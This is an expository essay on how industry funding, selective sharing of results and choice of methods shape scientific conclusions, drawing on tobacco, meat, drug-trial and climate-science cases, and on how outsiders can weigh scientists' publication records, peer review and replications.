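The tobacco industry could be a special case, so evidence from other industries is useful. *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* (Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues, 2026) classified 500 studies of meat and health published between 2014 and 2023. Of the 78 with declared ties to the meat industry, 54 (69 per cent) reached conclusions favourable to meat, compared with 28 of the 323 (9 per cent) that had no ties. The crude odds ratio is between 23 and 24, falling to 16.4 after adjustment for study design and quality. All 16 studies with an author from the meat industry or an organisation friendly to it reached favourable conclusions.

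The effect in medicine looks much smaller. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined research on drug and device studies and found that company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results and 1.34 times as likely to draw favourable conclusions. The equivalent figures are about 7 for the passive smoking reviews and 8 for meat. Part of the difference is arithmetic, because the ratio can't be large when most studies in the comparison group are already favourable. According to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 92 per cent of trials funded by industry alone favoured the sponsor's product, against 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. With the comparison group at 80 per cent, the ratio can't go above 1.25. Drug trials probably also leave less room for judgment,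 because researchers follow a protocol and count patients, whereas a reviewer of passive smoking decides which studies to believe.

Some of this has an innocent explanation. Companies prefer to pay for trials of drugs that already look promising, so their trials should succeed more often. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided this problem by looking at psychiatric trials that compared the same drugs under different sponsors. For example, the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials that its maker, Wyeth, paid for, and in one of the three trials with other funding. Across all her data, a drug looked 49 per cent more effective when its maker sponsored the trial.

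### Four ways to get the same correlation

A scientist's conclusions can match a sponsor's interests for at least four reasons. Payment may change what the scientist thinks or is willing to write. The sponsor may seek out scientists who already hold favorable views, choose the research questions, or pass on only the results it likes, which is selective sharing. Several of these can operate at once, but only the first involves any corruption of the scientist's judgment.

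Most people suspect that first possibility, but it is the hardest to demonstrate. Lundh and colleagues found that conclusions matched results less often in industry-sponsored studies than in others, so some authors may well be describing their own data too favourably. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) pooled eight research projects covering 2,725 trials. The projects that looked only at whether a company had paid found no clear exaggeration of a treatment's benefits. Those that looked at whether the company was in a position to influence the trial found that benefits were overstated by 12 per cent on average. This suggests that a company's control over a trial matters more than its funding, though the researchers want the result confirmed. It may not hold up, because *Association Between Commercial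 Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* (Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues), a preliminary analysis from a larger database, associated commercial funding in general with an exaggeration of about 10 per cent.

Sponsors' influence is easier to see in the choice of question. Navid Teimouri says in DeSmog's *Industry linked studies disproportionately advocate meat consumption* (2026) that meat does benefit some people, such as the undernourished, so a researcher can easily design a study whose result is known in advance. The choice of comparison can have the same effect. In *Industry study sponsorship and conflicts of interest* (2025), López-Moreno, Fresán and Marchena-Giráldez reviewed 44 trials of unprocessed red meat and risk factors for heart disease. Of the 23 trials that compared red meat with other animal protein, 16 found no difference, while 7 of the 10 that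 compared it with plant protein found red meat worse. A sponsor who wants a neutral result can therefore fund a competent trial that compares beef with chicken.

Barnes, Glantz and Hammond (2007), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke*, describe a study of secondhand smoke in sixteen cities that R.J. Reynolds originated and largely controlled, as part of the tobacco industry's effort to stop a federal workplace standard. The analysis combined workplaces that restricted smoking with those that did not, which made exposure at work look low compared with exposure at home. The industry could then cite the figures against smoking bans.

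### Misleading people with honest studies

Oostrom attributed most of the sponsorship effect she found to selective publication. Trials that made the sponsor's drug look good were more likely to be published, and the effect shrank when she included unpublished trials. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance, which makes it harder to hide a trial with unfavorable results.

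A sponsor can also share other people's work selectively. In June 1986 *The Times* of London ran a story headlined "passive smoking: no significant danger", about a study it said had involved more than 12,000 people. The industry's Tobacco Advisory Council was using the article within three days. Peto and Doll (1986), in *Passive smoking*, pointed out that the study had data on only 47 married non-smokers with lung cancer. The study estimated that marriage to a smoker multiplied the risk by about 1.1, but the true figure could have been anywhere from 0.5 to 2.4, so it neither showed an effect nor ruled out a large one.

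Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, used a mathematical model to study how much damage this can do. In the model, scientists compare a familiar action that works half the time with a new one that is slightly better, but at first they don't know whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse. Those who favour the new action keep testing it, share their results with colleagues and update their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Policymakers do no research. They start out doubtful about the new action, and they hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who reads every study but forwards only those that make the new action look worse. In many runs, the scientists became nearly certain that the new action was better, while the policymakers became nearly certain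 that it was worse.

A small version with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose a company sells an old drug that cures half its patients. A rival drug cures 60 per cent, but for all anyone knows at the start it may cure only 40 per cent. Ten teams each try the rival drug on five patients and publish whatever they find:

| Patients cured, out of five | Number of studies | Cures minus failures in each study |
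|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 4 | +1 |
| 4 | 2 | +3 |
| 5 | 1 | +5 |

In all, the drug cures 30 of 50 patients, which is the expected 60 per cent. Each cure multiplies the odds that the new drug is the better one by 1.5 (0.6 / 0.4), and each failure divides them by 1.5, so only the surplus of cures over failures matters. A health minister who is 25 per cent confident in the new drug starts with odds of 1 to 3. The ten studies have a combined surplus of 10, so reading them all raises the odds to about 19 to 1, and the minister's confidence to 95 per cent.

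Ministers seldom read ten studies, and this one instead talks to two of the teams, each of which cured three patients out of five. Their combined surplus of 2 would raise the minister's confidence that the new drug is better to 43 per cent. But the company also sends the three studies in which most patients weren't cured, which have a combined surplus of −5. That brings the total to −3, and the minister's confidence falls to 9 per cent. If the same thing happens the following year, it falls to 3 per cent, by which time anyone who has read all the studies is practically certain that the new drug is better. All the studies were honest, the company forwarded genuine results, and the minister did the sums correctly.

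The minister's mistake was to treat the company's three studies as a random sample. Suppose the minister had known that ten teams were at work, and that the company forwarded every bad result and no good ones. The minister could then have inferred from the three studies that the other seven had gone well. A five-patient trial goes badly about 32 per cent of the time if the new drug is better, and 68 per cent of the time if it is worse, so three bad trials out of ten suggest that the new drug is better. The company's mailing alone should then have raised the minister's confidence in the drug from 25 per cent to about 90.

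In the full model, selective sharing works best when the real difference is small, the studies are small, many scientists are working on the question and policymakers listen to few of them. More scientists help the company because, if the minister still talks to only two teams, the extra teams mostly give the company more misleading chance results to forward. Weatherall and colleagues also modelled a sponsor who runs its own studies and publishes only the ones that suit it, which they call biased production. This sponsor does best with the smallest possible studies. With a thousand patients and a drug that cures 55 per cent of them, it could run a thousand one-patient studies and publish the 450 or so failures.

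These results come from a model in which policymakers never question why the propagandist is writing to them. Real policymakers may be more suspicious, or may weigh the evidence less accurately. The model also lets policymakers count a study twice if they hear about it from both a scientist and the propagandist. When the researchers removed this feature, the propagandist had less influence, but the pattern was much the same. The simulation can't prove that selective sharing delayed tobacco regulation, but it does show that a sponsor can mislead people who reason well, even if the sponsor commits no fraud and the scientists are honest.

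### Picking among honest methods

In the model of selective sharing, the sponsor does not influence the scientists. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how a sponsor can shift a whole field without changing anyone's mind. Its example is a group of drugs that doctors gave to patients with irregular heartbeats in the hope of preventing heart attacks.

Around 1980 cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs for irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to test whether patients lived longer, which took years and cost a great deal. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs made the heartbeat more regular, which took days or weeks. The drug companies funded the quicker method, which gave their drugs good results. The researchers who used it published more, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and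 in time even scientists without industry money adopted it. Then a large trial that measured deaths found that the drugs were killing people. Estimates of the death toll run to tens of thousands, possibly hundreds of thousands.

Morganroth had recommended the same method before he worked with the companies, and they hired him because of his views, so he could say truthfully that he didn't hold those views because of their money. Holman and Bruner call this industrial selection. In their simulation, twenty scientists always follow their evidence but use slightly different methods. A company gives extra resources to anyone whose method makes its drug look good, and newcomers tend to learn their methods from the most productive people in the field. Even modest funding made the group less likely to settle on the truth. An independent agency that funded the most productive scientists made things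 worse, because industry money had helped to make them productive. The agency improved matters only if it ignored the work that industry had paid for.

Sponsors can select topics in the same way. Weatherall and colleagues report that the tobacco industry's research committee supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, whose sound research showed that asbestos causes lung cancer. The committee did not need to influence him, because every paper about asbestos gave cigarette makers something else to blame for the disease.

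### Fisher, Berkson and Eysenck

Industrial selection is a reason to check what a scientist was saying before the funding began. The best-known scientist to doubt that smoking causes lung cancer was Ronald Fisher, a geneticist who had founded much of modern statistics. In the late 1950s he suggested that the same genes might dispose people both to smoke and to develop cancer. He was then a paid consultant to the British tobacco manufacturers' research committee, and he also had a personal interest as a pipe smoker. But he had worked on heredity for decades, and since the 1920s he had taught that randomised experiments are the reliable way to tell causes from correlations. Nobody had ever assigned people at random to smoke, so he might well have raised the objection without a fee.

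The dates are even clearer for Joseph Berkson, the chief medical statistician at the Mayo Clinic. In 1946 he showed that comparing groups of hospital patients can produce associations that don't exist in the general population. The first major studies of smoking and lung cancer appeared four years later. Several of them used hospital patients, and Berkson objected. He had contacts with the tobacco industry, which made good use of his criticisms, but the industry can't have paid for an argument he published before it needed one.

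So it would be unfair to call Fisher or Berkson a hired voice. But their independence is less helpful to the public in judging the dispute, because the tobacco industry helped decide how often people heard from them and how seldom people heard from statisticians who had considered the same objections and thought the evidence held up.

Hans Eysenck, a psychologist at the Institute of Psychiatry in London, is a harder case. He too had his theory before his funding. He made his name studying personality in the 1940s and later argued that it explained much of the association between smoking and cancer. In 1996 *The Independent* reported that he had received more than £800,000 from American tobacco interests. He and Ronald Grossarth-Maticek published studies reporting that people with a supposedly cancer-prone personality died of cancer at many times the normal rate, and that a small amount of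 psychotherapy prevented most of the deaths. Other researchers said in the early 1990s that these results were too good to be true. In 2019 an enquiry by King's College London, which the institute had since joined, judged 26 of the pair's publications unsafe.

The enquiry judged the papers unsafe because of their data and implausible results, so they would have been unsafe whoever had paid for them. Eysenck's funding was a good reason to examine them closely, but no one could have used it to predict what the examination would find, or to distinguish him from Berkson, whose 1946 paper statisticians still teach.

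### Is it an ad hominem argument?

Scientists whose funding comes up in a dispute often accuse their critics of the ad hominem fallacy, attacking a person instead of answering the argument. Roig-Loscertales (2026) makes a careful version of this complaint in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, arguing that nobody has identified a clear mechanism by which industry money produces systematic error, so we should give up the idea of "funding bias" and stop treating private money as discrediting. Holman and Bruner quote three industry scientists who call the suspicion "completely irrational" because scientists in companies, government and universities all had the same training.

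Anyone who can follow Fisher's reasoning about genes should judge it on its merits, and it is a fallacy to argue that smoking causes cancer because the tobacco manufacturers paid him. But most of his audience couldn't follow the reasoning. They relied on his testimony that the objection was serious and that the other evidence didn't refute it, and a witness's interests are relevant to how far his testimony should be trusted. This is why lawyers may ask an expert witness who is paying.

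The passive smoking reviews also show how far to discount a sponsored claim. If authors with industry ties would call passive smoking harmless almost regardless of the facts, a reader learns almost nothing when they do. Such a claim may deserve almost no weight, but a reader shouldn't take it as evidence for the opposite unless they know how the sponsor selected it, as in the example of the minister.

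The unpublished trials Oostrom describes provide one mechanism of the kind said to be missing. Shared training doesn't prevent bias either if the sponsor chooses among equally well-trained people. Roig-Loscertales's argument is stronger for a single large trial that its researchers registered in advance and reported in full, because the sponsor can then select little except the question.

Climate sceptics often reply that government grants corrupt mainstream scientists in the same way. Every scientist has a funder, so the important question is whether the funder gains from a particular answer. A cigarette company loses sales if smoking is shown to cause cancer, but a national research council has no product to protect if the planet warms less than expected. Scientists in a field that depends on grants may still tend to oversell their results, as Goldman allows, but that pressure is weaker,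 and critics within the field can benefit from exposing it.

A better objection is that money isn't the only interest. *Retailers' knowledge of tobacco harm reduction*, which came from a group with a grant from the U.S. Smokeless Tobacco Company, lists wanting smokers to switch to less dangerous products as a competing interest. The paper calls it naive to worry more about funding than about beliefs and goals. This is a fair point, and the scientists who feared regulation more than cigarettes are an example of it. However, a reader can often guess a scientist's convictions from the work itself, which is seldom true of a contract.

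### Payments nobody mentioned

The health minister could not have corrected for the company's mailing without knowing that it came from the company. This is the main reason hidden funding is worse than disclosed funding. Concealment can also be a warning sign, since people who hide a payment usually expect their audience to mind. Undeclared ties were common in both of the large comparisons. Three quarters of the passive smoking reviews named no source of funding. Teimouri and colleagues couldn't establish whether 99 of the meat studies had industry ties. Of those 99, 23 per cent reached favourable conclusions, compared with 9 per cent of the clearly independent studies.

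The statistician P. N. Lee, first author of the study that *The Times* misreported, published a book in 1992 arguing that passive smoking posed no hazard. Law (1993), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, found it misleading that the book didn't mention Lee's consultancy for the tobacco industry. A reader who knew about the consultancy could still have learned from Lee's criticisms of particular studies, but would not have mistaken the book for a neutral survey.

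Willie Soon, an astrophysicist at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, has long argued that changes in the sun explain much of recent global warming. In February 2015 *The New York Times* reported, citing documents Greenpeace obtained under freedom of information law, that Soon had received more than $1.2 million from fossil fuel interests over about a decade and had failed to disclose it in most of his papers. In correspondence with his funders he described papers, and testimony he prepared for Congress, as "deliverables". The word is ordinary in grant reports and doesn't prove that anyone dictated his conclusions, and Soon said the money had never influenced them. But it does show that the funders could regard the papers as something they had paid for, which readers couldn't know when a paper didn't disclose the funding.

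Richard Doll is hard to classify as either independent of industry or bought by it. With Austin Bradford Hill he produced some of the first strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and in 1986 he was one of the two people who rebuked the Tobacco Advisory Council for exploiting a newspaper story. In 2006, the year after his death, *The Guardian* reported that the chemical company Monsanto was paying him $1,500 a day as a consultant in the mid-1980s. While he was a Monsanto consultant, he told an Australian royal commission that there was no evidence that Agent Orange, a herbicide the company had manufactured, caused cancer. He also took a fee from chemical companies for a review that largely cleared vinyl chloride of causing cancers other than liver cancer. His defenders replied that he gave such fees to his Oxford college and that scientists of the time didn't routinely declare them.

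Monsanto had no obvious stake in cigarettes, and the studies of smoking began decades before the fees that *The Guardian* described, so the payments give no reason to doubt those studies. But a reader would have been right to want a second source for his opinions on Agent Orange and vinyl chloride. An interest bears on particular claims, so it makes little sense to ask whether a scientist is "industry-funded" without asking which industry and on what subject. The defence about custom also has some force. Teimouri and colleagues found that, even now, only 33 of 63 studies that declared meat industry money also declared a conflict of interest, which looks more like confusion about the rules than concealment. An outsider can learn most from a missing disclosure when the journal had asked for one.

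### Statements against interest

Funding can also make a claim more believable. A statement against interest harms the finances or standing of the speaker or the speaker's sponsor. American courts admit some such statements as an exception to the rule against hearsay, on the theory that people seldom say damaging things about themselves unless they believe them. The two industry-affiliated reviews that found passive smoking harmful were statements against interest. Authors with those ties would have been very unlikely to reach that conclusion if the evidence had pointed the other way, so a reader in 1995 could have learned more from either review than from any of the other 29.

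Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted the quality of the temperature records that climate scientists relied on. In 2010 he helped found Berkeley Earth, a project to reanalyse them. About a quarter of its early funding came from a foundation run by Charles Koch, whose company refines oil and who has funded a good deal of opposition to climate policy. In 2011 the project reported that the land had warmed about as much as other groups had said, and in 2012 Muller wrote that humans were almost entirely the cause.

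Climate scientists learned little from this result, because several groups had already found the same thing. But it was good evidence for a layperson who suspected those groups of shading their results, since Muller had shared the suspicion and a funder with the opposite interest had helped pay for his test. The importance of the Koch grant is easy to overstate, because other donors and a government laboratory also paid, and the project said that its funders had no say in the results. Muller probably had more at stake in his reputation as a critic, and even losing that had benefits, because a critic who changes his mind attracts press coverage.

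An outsider should therefore check that the scientist really gave something up. Outsiders never hear some of the most valuable statements that scientists make against their own interest. *There is No Scope for Tobacco Funded Research in our Society* describes a letter to Philip Morris's chief scientist from Ragnar Rylander, a professor of environmental medicine whom the company paid $150,000 a year. In it, Rylander discussed rat experiments that had found the smoke drifting off a burning cigarette more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales, and he noted the more advanced damage to the animals' noses. Other cardiologists could at least see that Winkle had changed his mind about the heart drugs. He was enthusiastic about them at first, then identified a risk of deadly side effects and started testing them more rigorously, and the companies cancelled his contracts. A doctor who knew that history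 had good reason to read Winkle before Morganroth.

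## What a publication record shows

Counting papers is the easiest way to judge a publication record and also the easiest to misuse. A reader who trusted the longest publication lists would have sided with the cardiologists who tested heart drugs by the quick method. A reader can also look at how much of the work concerns the question in dispute, where it was published, who reviewed it, and whether the findings held up when other people checked them.

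### Counting papers

For *Expert Credibility in Climate Change* (2010), Anderegg, Prall and colleagues collected the names of 1,372 researchers who had taken a public position on whether humans caused most of the recent warming. The 903 "convinced" researchers had helped write the physical science volume of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2007 report, or had signed statements that agreed with it. The 472 "unconvinced" had signed statements or petitions that disagreed with it. (Three people were on both lists.) Anderegg and colleagues counted each person's climate publications in Google Scholar, set aside anyone with fewer than 20, and ranked the rest. The cutoff removed about 80 per cent of the unconvinced and less than 10 per cent of the convinced.

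| Researchers | Number | Unconvinced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the lists | 1,372 | 472 | 34% |
| At least 20 climate publications | 908 | 93 | 10% |
| The 200 most published | 200 | 5 | 2.5% |
| The 100 most published | 100 | 3 | 3% |
| The 50 most published | 50 | 1 | 2% |

The last three rows are the source of the often-repeated claim that 97 to 98 per cent of the most active climate researchers accept human-caused warming. The first row is no guide to opinion in the field, because people who organise petitions try to collect as many names as they can. The useful finding is how fast the share falls when only published researchers are counted.

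In *Climate change sceptics are less 'credible' scientists, finds survey* (Dacey, 2010), Lorraine Whitmarsh, a social scientist at Cardiff University, said that the method used to compile the lists left out people who work behind the scenes and may hold less extreme views. Anderegg and colleagues conceded that they could not draw conclusions about scientists who had signed nothing, but pointed to surveys that had asked researchers directly and found similar agreement. Saffron O'Neill and Max Boykoff objected to grouping sceptics, contrarians and deniers together. In *Reply to O'Neill and Boykoff* (2010), Anderegg, Prall and Harold answered that they had sorted people only by what they signed, because finer categories would have meant guessing at motives.

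A more damaging problem is that 619 of the convinced contributed to the 2007 report. The panel picks its authors partly for their research, while anyone could sign a petition, so some of the gap in output came from how the groups were selected. Anderegg and colleagues say they got similar results when they left out the report's authors and used only people who had signed a statement, which deals with most of the objection.

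The same problem is worse in Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019), *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*, which compared 386 prominent contrarians with 386 scientists. Only 224 of the contrarians had at least one climate paper in the Web of Science, a large index of journals. Those 224 had published 3,367 papers, while the 224 most cited scientists had published 12,665. But the scientists were chosen for being the most cited in the field, so almost any group would compare poorly with them. The contrarians were drawn from speakers and authors at the Heartland Institute, a think tank that opposes climate regulation, and from a database kept by the campaigning website DeSmog, so they included politicians and business people. In an *Addendum* (2020), Petersen and colleagues explained these choices and agreed that, given how they had picked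 the groups, it would be "tautological" to present the gap in scientific authority as a finding on its own. Eight people had qualified for both groups, several of them only because they shared a name with someone else.

What they wanted to show was the mismatch between research and publicity. Their counts of media articles that named someone from each group are less simple than the headline figure, which was that contrarians appeared in 49 per cent more articles:

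| Compared | All outlets: contrarians | All outlets: scientists | 30 mainstream outlets: contrarians | 30 mainstream outlets: scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 386 in each group | 26,072 | 17,530 | 2,482 | 2,463 |
| The 224 published contrarians and 224 top scientists | 16,670 | 15,896 | 1,619 | 2,235 |

Most of the 49 per cent came from blogs and minor outlets and from people who had never published research. In the mainstream press, the top scientists got much more coverage than the contrarians who had published research. Even so, those contrarians averaged about 15 media articles for each research paper, compared with fewer than 2 for the less eminent scientists in the sample. A climate sceptic in the news may have a real publication record or none, and readers have to look the person up to find out.

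### Eminence in another field

Frederick Seitz's publication record would have looked strong by almost any count. He was one of the founders of solid-state physics in the 1930s and later president of the US National Academy of Sciences and then of Rockefeller University. In June 1996 he wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that he had never seen a worse corruption of peer review than in the climate panel's latest report, because one chapter had been changed after the reviewers had finished. Two years later he wrote the covering letter for a petition against the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions. The organisers sent the petition to scientists with an article laid out like one from the Academy's journal, which had never published it. The Academy publicly dissociated itself from the petition.

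Seitz had done no research on climate. His accusation about the chapter concerned procedure, so it didn't depend on such research. Benjamin Santer, the chapter's lead author, replied that the panel's rules required changes in response to comments, and readers could compare the two accounts. But the petition asked people to accept a judgment about how carbon dioxide affects the climate, and Seitz's distinction in physics was very weak evidence on that question. Anderegg made this point in Scientific American's *Experto Crede* (2010) by noting that cardiologists don't prescribe chemotherapy, although they are doctors.

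Long lists of dissenting scientists usually include many people who have not worked on the disputed question. The 1995 Leipzig Declaration against the climate consensus had 105 signatories, but according to *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, many worked in unrelated fields and 12 denied having signed it. The Discovery Institute, which campaigns against the theory of evolution, has a list of more than 1,000 doubters that includes surgeons and civil engineers. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* points out that if "scientist" is defined this broadly, the world has at least 10 million scientists, and 1,000 dissenters are compatible with 99.99 per cent agreement. Five hundred dissenters who had all worked on the disputed question would be stronger evidence of disagreement among experts.

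People can disagree about how narrowly to define that question. Some critics told Anderegg and colleagues that they should have counted only people who study how to detect warming and attribute it to a cause. Anderegg and colleagues replied that this would make the convinced group much smaller but leave almost nobody in the unconvinced one. They also thought it too strict, because much of the evidence comes from basic physics that is older than attribution research. A strict definition can also wrongly exclude a dissenter, so the reader should check whether the person's publication record fits the specific claim. Joseph Berkson was not a lung specialist, but his objection to the early smoking studies concerned the sampling of hospital patients, and he was as well qualified as anyone to judge that.

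### Journals and symposia

The tobacco industry understood that research needs to appear somewhere respectable before anyone can cite it. Between 1965 and 1993, organisers published the proceedings of 11 symposia on passive smoking. Six of the symposia had tobacco industry sponsors, and for two of those six the sponsorship was not disclosed. Bero reports in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* that none of the 11 proceedings was peer reviewed, although six appeared as special issues of medical journals. A layperson who saw the journal's name on the cover could easily have mistaken a special issue for an ordinary one.

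*Sponsored symposia on environmental tobacco smoke* (1994) compared all 297 symposium articles on passive smoking with a random sample of 100 journal articles. It found that 46 per cent of the symposium articles agreed with the tobacco industry that passive smoking is harmless, compared with 20 per cent of the journal articles. Authors with industry ties wrote 35 per cent of the symposium articles and 6 per cent of the journal articles.

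That difference could have been one of opinion alone, so Barnes and Bero (1997) then measured quality in *Scientific quality of original research articles on environmental tobacco smoke*. They compared 68 symposium articles with 68 randomly chosen articles from peer-reviewed journals, all reporting original research on health effects. Two assessors scored each article from 0 to 1 without knowing who had written it, where it had appeared or what the study was meant to test. The symposium articles scored lower, even after Barnes and Bero allowed for study design, topic, conclusion and acknowledged funding. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large less than 3 per cent of the time.

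The scores were not associated with who had paid for the research or with what it concluded. So the venue was some evidence of how carefully the authors had worked, whichever side they were on, but it did not reveal the sponsor. A reader has to check the authors' interests separately.

Peer review is also limited because referees can judge only the data an author sends them, and readers of the published paper cannot see what was left out. In the early 1990s the tobacco industry's lawyers at Covington & Burling managed a study of smoking among Japanese couples. The industry wanted to use it to challenge an influential 1981 paper on lung cancer in the wives of smokers, arguing that the paper had counted some smokers as non-smokers. The industry's consultant P. N. Lee published the results in 1995 as sole author. Ten years later E. Yano, one of the original Japanese investigators, who had kept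 the data, reported that Lee's analysis left out figures that did not support the industry's argument, and that the full data changed the conclusion.

### Going over 38 papers again

A result that other scientists have reproduced is stronger evidence than one that has only passed review by two referees. In 2012 Rasmus Benestad of the Norwegian Meteorological Institute began repeating the analyses in papers that disagreed with mainstream climate science. He and six colleagues covered 38 of them in *Learning from mistakes in climate research* (2015) and released their code so that anyone could check the work.

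The paper that started the project, by Ole Humlum and colleagues, explained past temperatures by natural cycles, perhaps of the moon and sun. Dana Nuccitelli, one of Benestad's co-authors, wrote in *The Guardian* that the cycles matched about 4,000 years of data from Greenland ice but did not match at all in the previous 6,000 years, which Humlum's team had discarded. Many of the other papers also ignored evidence that didn't fit. Some used the wrong statistical test, or treated two explanations as rivals when both could be true. Benestad added in RealClimate's *Let's learn from mistakes* (2015) that most of the authors had not worked in climate research for long.

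Some accounts of the result are stronger than others. Quartz, in *There is still scientific research that says man-made climate change is a myth*, reported that all 38 papers had flaws, and that correcting them would probably make the results match the consensus or leave them inconclusive. Katharine Hayhoe, another co-author, made a stronger claim that does not appear in the published abstract. In a Facebook post quoted by the World Economic Forum (2017), she said that every one of the analyses had an error that, when corrected, brought it into line with the consensus.

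Even the weaker version needs a comparison that the study doesn't have. Benestad and colleagues deliberately chose the most visible contrarian papers, to learn why they had reached different answers, and did not examine any mainstream papers in the same way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that determined critics could find a flaw in 38 of 38 papers with wrong conclusions and in 30 of 38 with correct ones. Finding a flaw in a paper should then raise the odds that its conclusion is wrong by only about a quarter. The Humlum case is much stronger evidence than the total of 38, because a reader can see that the flaw was fatal to that paper's argument.

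In a blog post, the climatologist Judith Curry (2019) called the study "twaddle" and argued that the literature is broad enough to support several different accounts of the climate. As evidence, she noted how few papers appear in the bibliographies of both the intergovernmental panel and its sceptical rival, the Nongovernmental International Panel. But two groups that each cited only what suited them would also have few papers in common, even in long bibliographies, whatever the literature as a whole showed.

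### If the majority runs the journals

All these checks rely on editors, referees and other scientists, most of whom hold the majority view. A dissenter can reasonably object that the test is circular, because the majority keeps dissenting papers out of the journals and then cites the dissenters' thin records as proof that they are not worth hearing. If journals reject all dissent regardless of its quality, a thin record is equally likely whether the dissenter is right or wrong, so by Goldman's ratio it is not evidence either way.

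Referees can be biased. In 1977 the psychologist Michael Mahoney reported an experiment in which he sent 75 referees versions of a single manuscript with identical methods but different results. Referees rated the paper much more harshly when its results contradicted their own views. In an embarrassing example from climate science, Phil Jones of the University of East Anglia told a colleague in a 2004 email, later stolen and published, that he would keep two papers out of the climate panel's next report even if he had to redefine what counted as peer-reviewed literature. The papers got into the report anyway, according to Scientific American.

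The obvious way to settle whether journals suppress sceptical papers would be to compare how often they reject sceptical and mainstream papers of equal quality. Stephen Schneider, a co-author of the 2010 study who had edited the journal *Climatic Change* since the 1970s, complained, correctly, that the people alleging suppression had no such figures. The majority had none either, although editors are better placed to collect them.

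Anderegg and colleagues looked instead at researchers' training and field, which climate journals don't control. In a sample of the unconvinced, 30 per cent had no documented doctorate in a natural science, compared with an estimated 5 per cent of researchers in a survey of the field. Nearly half of the rest worked mainly in geology. These differences offer an ordinary explanation for much of the gap in output, though they don't prove that editors treated the qualified minority fairly. The publication counts also came from Google Scholar, which covers journals friendly to sceptics.

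Benestad's difficulty getting published is further evidence that journals do not shut out dissenters. Five journals rejected his paper before a sixth accepted it. By his account in RealClimate, the harshest referees at the first two were Richard Tol and Ross McKitrick, both critics of mainstream climate research, and McKitrick was reviewing criticism of his own work. McKitrick replied that the editors had chosen him for that reason and that other referees had agreed with him. Whoever was right about the paper, editors had given prominent dissenters a say in whether it was published.

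Citations are more open to the circularity objection than publications are, since scientists tend to cite work they agree with and build on. When Petersen and colleagues traced citations from about 50,000 other climate researchers, 20 per cent went to the 224 top scientists and about 1 per cent to the 224 published contrarians. That gap reflects both quality and agreement, and we can't tell from the figures how much each contributes. The best answer to the objection is a test run independently of the majority, such as the one Richard Muller helped set up at Berkeley Earth.

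### Two well-published dissenters

Richard Lindzen and John Christy are hard cases for sorting the two sides by publication record. Lindzen was a professor of meteorology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for thirty years, has published more than 200 papers and was a lead author of one chapter of the climate panel's 2001 report. Christy, of the University of Alabama in Huntsville, worked on the same report. Three of Anderegg's 1,372 researchers appeared on both lists, but only Christy belonged on both. The other two were there by mistake: an oceanographer whom a documentary had quoted selectively, and a mathematician who withdrew his name from a letter when he found it there.

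Lindzen's best-known argument against large warming is the "iris" hypothesis of 2001. He proposed that as tropical seas warm, the area of high cloud above them shrinks, so more heat escapes. Other groups tested this against satellite data and mostly found the effect weak or absent. In 2009 he and Yong-Sang Choi published a new analysis that again implied little warming, but critics showed that the result depended heavily on the choice of start and end dates. Lindzen later told *The New York Times* that the paper contained embarrassing mistakes. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* rejected a revised version, which came out in a Korean journal in 2011. But in 2015 two scientists at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology reported that a climate model with an iris effect matched some observations better, though it still produced substantial warming.

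Christy and his colleague Roy Spencer published the first satellite record of temperatures in the lower atmosphere in 1990. For years it showed little warming, and sceptics relied on it. Then other scientists found that the pair had not allowed for the satellites' gradual loss of height. In 2005, scientists also found an error in the pair's correction for changes in the time of day the satellites passed overhead. Christy and Spencer revised their record, which now shows clear warming, although less than most other records do.

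Both men pass the tests of volume, relevance and venue. An outsider had good reason to listen to them, and we know their colleagues did because they spent so much time checking the men's work. Both also accepted at least some corrections, as Helen Longino asks of dissenters. They do worse on how well their central claims survived, which an outsider who looked only at the length of their publication lists would have missed.

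### Five authors for the Department of Energy

In 2025 Chris Wright, the US energy secretary and a former fracking executive, chose Christy, Spencer, Curry, the economist McKitrick and the physicist Steven Koonin to write a government report on climate change. They started work in early April and had until 28 May to deliver a draft. *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate* appeared on 29 July. In it, the five accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but argued that many models exaggerate the warming, that the economic harm is smaller than people commonly believe, and that American emission cuts would have an effect too small to detect.

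On the same day, the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to rescind its 2009 endangerment finding, the legal basis for limiting greenhouse gases from vehicles, and cited the report in support.

Christy, Spencer and Curry have long records in atmospheric science. However, the report also covers crops, sea level, deaths from heat and cold, and the economics of climate policy, where most of the five have published little or nothing. The department's own staff reviewed the draft, but nobody outside the government refereed it before publication, and the public could comment only afterward. A reader who trusted the report because the five had published in journals would have been giving it credit for refereeing that only their journal papers had gone through.

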